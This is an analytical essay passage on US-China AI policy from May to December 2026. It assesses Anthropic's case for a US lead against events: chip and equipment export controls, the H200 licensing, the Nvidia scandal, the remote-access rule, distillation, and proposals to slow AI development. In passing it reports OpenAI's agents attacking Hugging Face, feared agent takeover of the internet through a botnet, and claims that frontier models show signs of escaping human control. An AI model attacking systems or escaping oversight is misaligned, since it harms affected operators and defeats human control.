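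A policymaker who is unsure about the timeline can still weigh the two cases. Suppose, for illustration, that the controls benefit the United States by four points if AI reshapes power within two years but harm it by two points if that takes ten. If p is the probability of the short timeline, the expected value is 4p − 2(1 − p), which is positive when p is more than one third. A policymaker who thinks Anthropic is probably wrong about the speed, but gives the short timeline a 40% chance, should therefore still support the controls, while one who gives it a 20% chance should oppose them.

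The result changes if the long-run harm is smaller than Ding fears, and Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that China would build its own chip industry anyway. The harm also comes mainly from banning chips, since equipment controls hold that industry back. So the case for restricting equipment is fairly strong on either timeline, but the case for restricting chips depends much more on AI changing the balance of power soon.

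## US-China policy from the Beijing summit to December 2026

Anthropic published the 2028 paper on 14 May 2026, the second day of President Trump's state visit to Beijing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joined the delegation late. Also on 14 May, an interviewer asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about reports that Washington had cleared sales of H200 chips to several large Chinese technology firms (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

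The paper doesn't mention Trump's visit to China, and it is unknown whether Anthropic chose the publication date because of it. Chhabra had made much of the same argument to senators five months earlier, so Anthropic didn't invent it for the visit. But the paper includes Firefox's bug fixes for April, so Anthropic can't have finished it long before Trump left. Anthropic ends the paper by warning that the American advantage "will be lost if it is given directly to our competitors", which reads like a criticism of the H200 sales.

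The two governments' actions in the seven months after the paper was published partly test its argument. Anthropic predicts how Beijing will respond to an American lead, and what will happen to that lead if Washington tightens its controls. By early December there was some evidence on the first prediction and almost none on the second.

### The May summit and Bessent's "lead"

The Atlantic Council's *What did Trump and Xi accomplish?* calls the summit "a big show" with "little to show for it". The two governments agreed to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and China agreed to buy farm products and Boeing jets, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*. Beijing reportedly didn't bring up American chip controls.

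Bessent spoke of "a lot of back and forth" over the H200 chip, which was hard to reconcile with what the Commerce Department had done. By 11 May, the department had already approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

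Bessent said the two countries would start talks on AI and agree on a protocol for best practices, mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He said the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China because "we are in the lead", and doubted the same talks would happen if China were as far ahead.

Bessent was explaining why Washington was willing to talk. His explanation sounds similar to Anthropic's claim that safety talks go best when the United States has a large lead. But Anthropic argues that a lead gives Washington influence over what Chinese labs do, and a government can feel secure enough to negotiate and still get nothing from the other side.

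The American lead was also small. Estimates from that month put it at four to eight months, much closer to Anthropic's neck-and-neck scenario than to its wide-lead one. So talks could start without a 12–24 month lead, though a larger lead might have produced better terms.

Chinese accounts of the negotiations treat neither country as the leader. Fudan University, for example, presents AI as one part of "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based this relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the American version was "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", a small move toward Beijing's wording, since Xi used the same three words.

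### The talks in Washington and Shenzhen

Xi made his planned visit to Washington in late September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. The name refers to AI in general. Trump wants official documents to use "super intelligence" for all AI because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

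Incident reports in China go only to the authorities, so Beijing may know about failures that American researchers have no other way to learn of. The incident channel could be useful if Beijing is willing to share what it knows.

In September, Trump, whose country was ahead in AI, showed less interest in limits than Xi did. A few weeks earlier, Trump had asked American AI companies not to slow down. Before the summit he said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. He gave up little by saying so, and China would benefit if the United States slowed down. But Anthropic, in arguing for a US lead, assumes that Washington would use its influence to make AI safer, and Trump wasn't asking for that.

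The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This was more specific than anything from the earlier summits, but it was one official's summary of a conversation, and there was no way to check whether either army complied.

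Four days before that meeting, the Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The leaders still met and promised to work together more closely on AI, although Ding had argued that tighter chip controls would make cooperation harder.

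This may be because Beijing saw Trump as its best protection against more controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, makes this argument in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. She says officials in Beijing believe divisions within the administration produced the latest restrictions, which gives them a reason to stay close to the president. If so, the controls gave Washington leverage, as Anthropic predicts.

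But this kind of leverage works only if Washington might relax the controls in return for something, and Anthropic wants them to stay. Congress was also considering bills that would make such a trade harder by turning export controls from a "bargaining chip" into law, as The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* puts it.

### Washington licensed the H200 and Beijing kept most of them out

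In Anthropic's neck-and-neck scenario, licensed chip sales to China are one of the things that keep Chinese labs close to American ones. Washington's January rule allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips under conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). For example, shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and a third party in the United States had to test the chips.

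Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a congressional committee that the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia a draft of those conditions early in 2026. Nvidia then asked the Chinese buyers Alibaba and ByteDance for edits, and Teter explained their position to American officials, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It isn't clear whether the department accepted any of their changes. In October a Chinese university with deep ties to the army bought H200s even though it was on an American export blacklist.

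Beijing let in far fewer chips than Washington approved. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, and gave no reason.

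Anthropic doesn't consider that Washington might loosen its rules and Beijing might refuse most of the chips. Beijing's refusal makes the licenses less dangerous than Anthropic feared. It also undercuts the main argument for granting them, that sales keep China dependent on American technology.

### The Nvidia scandal and the three bills

Three bills before Congress would do much to close the loopholes in chip controls, which is Anthropic's first recommendation. The bills had stalled for more than a year until a scandal at Nvidia changed the politics, according to *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* in the Hindustan Times.

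On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, the former chief executive of Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors. China denies that Alice Huang is a spy, Jensen Huang says he never believed she was one, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 1 December Jensen Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

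Two days later Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bills to the annual defense bill. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, he was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. As of early December, Congress had not voted on the package, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

| Bill | What it would do | Main limitation |
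|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access to advanced chips | The ban is certain to last only 18 months |
| MATCH Act | Restrict more kinds of chipmaking equipment, first by negotiating with allies and then by applying US rules abroad | Companies could still service restricted machines with US permission |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported chips, by location or inventory | The chip industry calls the technology untested |

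The OVERWATCH ban would mostly preserve current policy. Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200, and the administration already keeps them out of China. The bill would stop Trump or a successor from changing that, but perhaps only temporarily. According to Lau and colleagues, the ban in November's draft was permanent. If an 18-month ban began at the end of December 2026, it could expire in June 2028, midway through the year in which Anthropic wants to secure a US lead.

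The MATCH Act could matter more, because equipment limits how many chips China can make for itself. The Netherlands already stops ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet machines and its best deep ultraviolet ones. The bill would cover most of the remaining deep ultraviolet machines. By one estimate, Chinese factories have at least 340 of these, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. A ban on new machines would limit expansion, but the existing ones could keep making AI chips as long as someone maintained them. Anthropic specifically wanted to restrict servicing, but lawmakers softened that part of the bill.

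There are reasons to be cautious about banning servicing. A lithography specialist writing as Lithos Graphein told *Hindustan Times* that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines, a Chinese company could hire its local staff, take the machines apart and learn from them. The bill would also affect much more than AI, because Chinese factories use the same machines to make about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and household electronics. Beijing made a similar objection in July, when lawmakers first tried to add the three bills to the defense bill, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

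A former congressman, writing in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), cites as a warning a 1998 defense bill he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules, and the American industry suffered. The comparison is fair for ordinary chips and tools but weaker for the most advanced chips, because customers who want to avoid American technology don't yet have a good substitute for Nvidia's chips or ASML's best machines.

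### A rule against renting chips abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule on 15 November to close the gap that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad. Unusually, the bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split within the government. Its *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. Companies might therefore challenge the rule in court, and this is one reason a law would be more secure.

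Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the data center will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit applies to one data center or to several that share work. The rule can also apply to chips already in a data center if it starts renting them to a Chinese company.

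The limit equals about 760 H100s. These chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would need about 13 months to train a model like Meituan's LongCat 2.0. The limit would therefore prevent a Chinese lab from training a frontier model in a single rented data center. But the same chips could train a student model on 32 billion tokens of Claude's answers in under nine hours, so the rule would do almost nothing to stop the copying stage of distillation.

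According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what people see on social media and shopping sites. ByteDance needs such systems for TikTok. To enforce this exemption, inspectors would have to find out what a cluster of chips was being used for, which is much harder than counting the chips.

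Early reactions suggest that renting was a major source of compute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44–62 billion in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is about 18 to 25 times what the company in the Supermicro case spent on servers over two years. The forecast is only a rough guide because it may include lost sales to customers unconnected to China. If renting had doubled the compute available to Chinese labs, ending it would add about three months to the US lead, based on IFP's figures.

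*The Indian Express* also describes researchers who found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models and think they come from training on Blackwell chips. This is some of the best technical evidence so far that Chinese labs use banned chips. The patterns don't show whether a lab used smuggled chips in Beijing or rented ones in Malaysia, which were legal to use until November.

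Anthropic also asked for bigger enforcement budgets, but the Megaspeed case suggests that more agents would not help much if companies can persuade senior officials to intervene. According to *New York Times* reporting that Lau and colleagues summarize, Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Teter told Congress that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had given him permission to speak to the agents. A department spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

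### Distillation and American exports

There was less progress on the second recommendation, to restrict Chinese access to American models. NSTM-4 and the House committee's bill against distillation attacks both came before the paper. The three bills in the defense package concern chips and equipment, so they would not clarify the legal status of distillation.

In June 2026 an order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic had asked for restrictions on Chinese labs, but the order also excludes people from allied countries. The order is hard to reconcile with the paper's third recommendation, to spread American AI abroad, because a foreign hospital or bank can't build on a model that its staff aren't allowed to use.

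The administration was also promoting exports through its American AI Exports Program, which offers allies complete packages of chips, models, software and infrastructure. The November rule also formally canceled the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. But it introduced license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion.

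These are the kinds of markets where Anthropic fears that Huawei and Alibaba will build cheap data centers. The rule exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements, so Microsoft could expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company. A government that wants its own AI industry might then find Huawei more attractive. The rule is an example of how closing the loopholes can slow the export drive.

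### China's draft export controls and the Qiushi essay

On 16 October, Beijing proposed restricting China's own AI exports, a step that neither of Anthropic's scenarios includes. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but it could still serve foreigners through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

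The draft could slow the spread of Chinese models to data centers abroad, since exporters would have to wait for approval. It would also let Beijing decide which countries get the best models, which could give it more of the political influence Anthropic fears. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

In November Qiushi, the party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.

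In the KU Leuven model, a country that is behind stops racing only if it sees losing control of AI as bad enough. The essay is evidence that some people close to the Chinese leadership have grown more worried about losing control, even while Chinese models were only months behind. It doesn't require any lab to slow down, and it may have been partly a message to foreign governments. Still, it fits poorly with the idea that the United States needs a commanding lead before Beijing will take AI safety seriously.

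### Which scenario the events resemble

In early December 2026, the AI race still resembled Anthropic's neck-and-neck scenario, though American policy was moving toward the one with a wide US lead. The best Chinese model was about three months behind by Raschka's measure and several months further behind on hacking. Chinese firms were also selling more chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 in China in the first half of the year, according to Townhall, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But Washington had restricted offshore computing, Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China, and the three bills were close to passing.

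The new measures have not had time to affect the models. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license. Training a frontier model then takes weeks or months, so any effect is unlikely to appear before mid-2027.

If Chinese labs fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to say which of several changes caused it. In November alone, the US government restricted remote access, Nvidia stopped its licensed sales and the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List. At the same time, Beijing was keeping chips out and Anthropic was making its models harder to distill. If the labs don't fall behind, Anthropic could say that Washington acted too late or left gaps.

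It is just as hard to tell whether the 2028 paper changed American policy. A House committee had approved the OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, four months before the paper appeared, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Congress had dropped a similar measure from the previous year's defense bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. The scandal and the midterm elections made 2026 different, and Anthropic had no part in either. The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, which gave Republicans a reason to pass their own version first.

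Comparing Chinese labs would be more informative than watching the overall gap between Chinese and American labs. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly rely on rented American chips, while Meituan says it used Chinese ones. If rented chips matter as much as Anthropic believes, Alibaba and ByteDance should lose ground to Meituan once the remote-access rule takes full effect. If all three fall behind American labs at the same rate, the cause is more likely something they share, such as reduced access to Claude's answers.

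## The dispute over a safety-focused company arguing for a US lead

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted stronger safety measures, so its call for an American lead drew criticism that a chipmaker would not have faced for the same position. Some people who share its fears about AI think it is encouraging the race that makes AI dangerous. Others think the fears are marketing, or that the company wants Washington to hold back its competitors. In September 2026 Amodei complicated the dispute by asking the whole industry to slow down while keeping the United States ahead of China.

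### The argument that a lead buys time

Anthropic's argument is strongest if someone will build transformative AI whatever Anthropic does. A company worried about safety then has good reason to care who builds it first and how far behind the others are. A developer with a two-year lead can run a two-month safety test without losing its lead, which it couldn't do if its rival were only a month behind.

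Amodei (2026) reasons similarly about companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which describes a "race to the top" in which competition spreads safe practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in it. He says this works better for the leading company, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The same problem arises between countries, because each advance by an American lab gives Chinese labs a better model to learn from.

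Writers from IFP also want a US lead for this reason. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they recommend extending the lead "to buy more time to manage risks" and to gain leverage in negotiations. They also want the government to develop technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other, which the 2028 paper does not recommend.

### Objections from people who share Anthropic's fears

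AI companies were promoting the idea of a race with China more than a year before Anthropic's May 2026 paper. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, addressed a full-page newspaper ad to Trump that read "America Must Win the AI War". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, describes the ad and argues that the idea of a race serves the companies that promote it.

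The message may do more harm coming from Anthropic than from Wang, because people expect a safety-focused company to favor caution. If even Anthropic says the country must stay ahead, other companies can present their own haste as responsible. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, made a broader version of this objection in 2025, saying of Anthropic that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (Albergotti 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). He accepted that Anthropic's employees were sincerely worried.

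Someone can support Anthropic's policies and still dislike how it argues for them. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with Amodei about export controls in January 2026, but in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he doubted that "an aggressively adversarial framing" would lead to good outcomes. Falcucci responded to the September essay in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to *The Straits Times*. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but acknowledges that it didn't cover political leaders, who would decide whether to cooperate.

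Evidence that Chinese AI companies are careless about safety can support either side of the dispute. In December 2025, DeepSeek released a model without reporting any safety tests. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that the release strengthened the case for chip controls, but also gave American companies an excuse to cut corners on safety and made international agreements more urgent. The 2028 paper uses the same kind of evidence mainly to argue for a US lead.

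### Ding's charge of dogma and the shortage of critics

Ding complains in ChinAI that Anthropic holds its beliefs about China like religious doctrine and doesn't consider evidence against them. That is too strong a description of the whole paper, because Anthropic raises and answers the objections that scarcity will make Chinese labs more inventive and that controls will speed up China's chip industry. The charge fits better where Anthropic gives no argument, for example when it asserts that the country with the leading AI will shape the rules for everyone.

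Two weeks after publication, Ding was surprised by how little debate the paper had caused. He thought many of the people best qualified to criticize it either worked for Anthropic, as several former Biden administration officials did, or hoped to. This explanation is hard to test. Science and Technology Daily does report that Anthropic advertised for geopolitical analysts in March and April, at salaries of up to $295,000. But two weeks is a short time, and Amodei's essay in September drew criticism from many directions.

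### The charge of self-interest

*Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and said Anthropic was acting out of anxiety about competition. It alleged three commercial motives: to make Chinese labs look dependent on American technology, to get Washington to restrict them, and to win customers abroad. Its best evidence is an analysis by Morph, an American company, in which generating 50 million tokens with Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as with OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's.

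Anthropic's recommendations would probably help it commercially. Chip controls make it harder for cheaper Chinese rivals to train and serve models, and a law against distillation would protect Anthropic's main product from copying. Controls could also leave more chips for American buyers like Anthropic. Anthropic would still face competition from Chinese open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

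The timing also looks suspicious. *Transformer* reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was starting to prepare a share sale, and Chhabra made the company's case to the Senate that month. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors would presumably pay more for a company they expected the government to protect from cheap imitations.

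But the share sale can't be the origin of the position, because Amodei and Pottinger had called for strong export controls in January 2025, when Anthropic was a much smaller private company. Anthropic already had Chinese competitors then, so the timing weakens the charge about the share sale more than the general charge of self-interest.

Anthropic has also taken positions that cost it money or political favor:

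- **Customers:** Chhabra told senators that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company to refuse service to majority-Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world.
- **The US government:** In March 2026 Anthropic sued the government after the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.
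- **Releases:** Amodei says Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.
- **Regulation:** In Part 2, Amodei proposes a law that would require audits, independent testing and limits on how fast companies improve their models.

Critics reply that such rules could benefit Anthropic itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, for instance by making them too expensive for smaller competitors to follow. A company worth $2 trillion can afford auditors more easily than a start-up can. A common limit on the pace of AI development would also suit whoever was ahead when it took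 effect, because rivals would find it harder to catch up and overtake them.

Amodei's proposal doesn't fit the accusation of regulatory capture very well. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that Amodei says complying with AI rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one set of rules and protection from lawsuits. Albergotti, who reported Sacks' accusation, thinks Amodei and Clark aren't faking their concern.

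Nvidia's commercial interest is the opposite of Anthropic's, because tighter controls would reduce its sales in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked Amodei over chip controls in 2025, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Nvidia therefore stands to benefit from the usual argument against the controls, that they hand customers to Huawei, just as Anthropic does from the argument for them.

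### Why motives don't settle the argument

Anthropic supports chip controls and Nvidia opposes them. Both have a financial interest in the outcome, and they can't both be wrong, so a financial interest isn't enough to refute an argument. Whether the controls work depends on facts such as how many chips Huawei can make, regardless of who is arguing.

When a company stands to gain from an argument, the mere fact that it makes the argument is weaker evidence that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Anthropic would publish its case if the case were sound, and an 80% chance if it were not. A reader who starts at 50% should then move only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, on seeing it published. A statement that harms the speaker is stronger evidence. If there were a 90% chance that Anthropic would admit to a safety failure that had happened, and only a 10% chance that it would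 admit to one that had not, the admission should move the same reader from 50% to 90%.

The paper's arguments need to be assessed separately from Anthropic's motives, which matter most when outsiders can't check a claim. Epoch AI's estimates support Anthropic's figure for Huawei's share of chip production, so readers don't have to trust the company about that. They have to rely much more on Anthropic's word for its claims about fraudulent accounts and its forecast of a 12–24 month lead.

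Mowshowitz has no commercial interest in Claude and calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", yet he supports the three export-control bills that Amodei backs. His support doesn't prove that the bills are right, but it shows that someone can favor them without wanting to sell Claude.

### From the 2028 paper to a call to slow down

In July 2026, two months after the paper, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for "pacing" automated AI research. Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible, not to begin one immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

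Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

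He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave safety researchers "even an extra year or two". On this view, the US could use its lead to slow down, a use that the paper's wide-lead scenario does not include.

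His plan has three parts:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each company and check that it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with legal permission from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to bringing in the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish unfavorable findings. But it points out that letting others watch Anthropic would not slow the company down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently resigned from Anthropic, had accused the industry of gambling with people's lives.

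On 30 November, in Part 2, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. He wants a law that makes every frontier lab wait 60–90 days.

*Tech Trenches* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the six-week delay, and that Anthropic's new products still came out before the share sale. However, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would have legal consequences. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, but this is poor evidence that the announcement was a sales pitch, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

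The slowdown looks small compared with Anthropic's recent gains in speed. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. At that speed, Anthropic could stop all research for six weeks and, six weeks after resuming, reach the point it would have reached at its old pace without stopping.

### Replies from Washington and Beijing

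The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the September essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Trump rejected it a day later, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*.

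*The New Indian Express* answers Trump's question by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. But his theory supports the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that suit it, so it doesn't defend Amodei.

A better objection to slowing down is that delay would harm people. *ModelTalk* discusses how an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures, as well as a response from Sacks that raised product liability as an alternative. Amodei takes the harm from delay seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also agrees that companies should be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but doesn't think lawsuits alone can make AI safe.

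China's state-run *Global Times* called the September essay a "Cold War playbook". Its article *Targeting China's AI* says Amodei wants to choke off China's technology first and negotiate afterwards. It lists his demands for bans on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and better protection of model weights. (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes the "playbook" phrase to Xi, but it is the newspaper's.) The complaint about the bans is accurate, as Amodei's plan combines talks with "holding the line on export controls". The newspaper agrees that AI could get out of control but offers no plan of its own for slowing AI down.

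In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual slowdown, whereas Anthropic wants chip controls to preserve a US lead.

Any agreement would also need a way to catch cheating. Amodei compares a limit on how fast AI improves itself to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. *The New Indian Express* replies that satellites can count missiles, while a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Ding suggests that chips might one day help verify an agreement, and warns that tighter controls would undermine this. If China replaces American chips with its own, the United States will have less chance to build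 monitoring into the chips China uses.

### Can the United States slow down and stay ahead?

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and American labs drop to half speed while Chinese labs keep their usual pace. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so it lasts 14 months. By then American labs are seven months behind where they would otherwise have been. If they stopped completely, the lead would last only seven months, but the delay would be the same. Under these assumptions, the United States can't delay its own progress by more than the length of its lead without falling behind China.

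Amodei's "extra year or two" is about as long as the 12–24 month lead in the 2028 paper. The United States could use that lead for all the caution he wants, but it would lose its military advantage because China would have caught up by the end. The lead in 2026 was much shorter, and Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

ChinaTalk challenges the assumption that Chinese labs would keep their usual pace. It compares them to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save energy. If American labs held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might barely change. But delaying releases wouldn't slow research inside American labs.

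Limiting American labs' compute would slow that research, but it would also shorten their lead. By IFP's figures, halving their compute would take about 3.25 months off the lead, half of the 6.5 months that remain after distillation. *ChinaTalk* concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably stay ahead. If Anthropic stops Chinese labs from distilling American models, the lead should grow, but an American slowdown will then do less to slow China.

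The measures Anthropic has taken so far are too small to test any of this. According to Lifland, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Three days is about 2% of a four-month lead. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and other companies aren't waiting.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of the waiting periods:

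| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait before using each new model for research | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The waiting periods have a larger effect than the training delay, partly because they apply to every new model. The delay they cause is still well under a year, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the trend from 14 to 60 days continued, a wait of about six months would cause a one-year delay.

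A 60-day rule would be enough to bring the two aims into conflict. If Chinese labs were not delayed, a 126-day delay would exceed the three-month lead in Raschka's comparison and use up about half of the eight-month lead in CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If CAISI's estimate is right, Amodei could accept the delay and still keep a small lead. If Raschka's is right, he would need Chinese labs to slow down too, either because they had less to copy or because Beijing agreed to it.

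Lifland thinks safety work needs many years, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that Washington is serious about a deal. If Beijing raced anyway, he would want American labs to resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. This fallback is close to Amodei's plan, and the two disagree mainly about whether to try a pause first.

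Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* doubts that world leaders would set aside politics and self-interest for the joint pause the AI Futures Project proposes. Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build AI first, but also because of AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined. If he would not, he and the critics who want a pause disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a larger lead over China would not resolve that disagreement.
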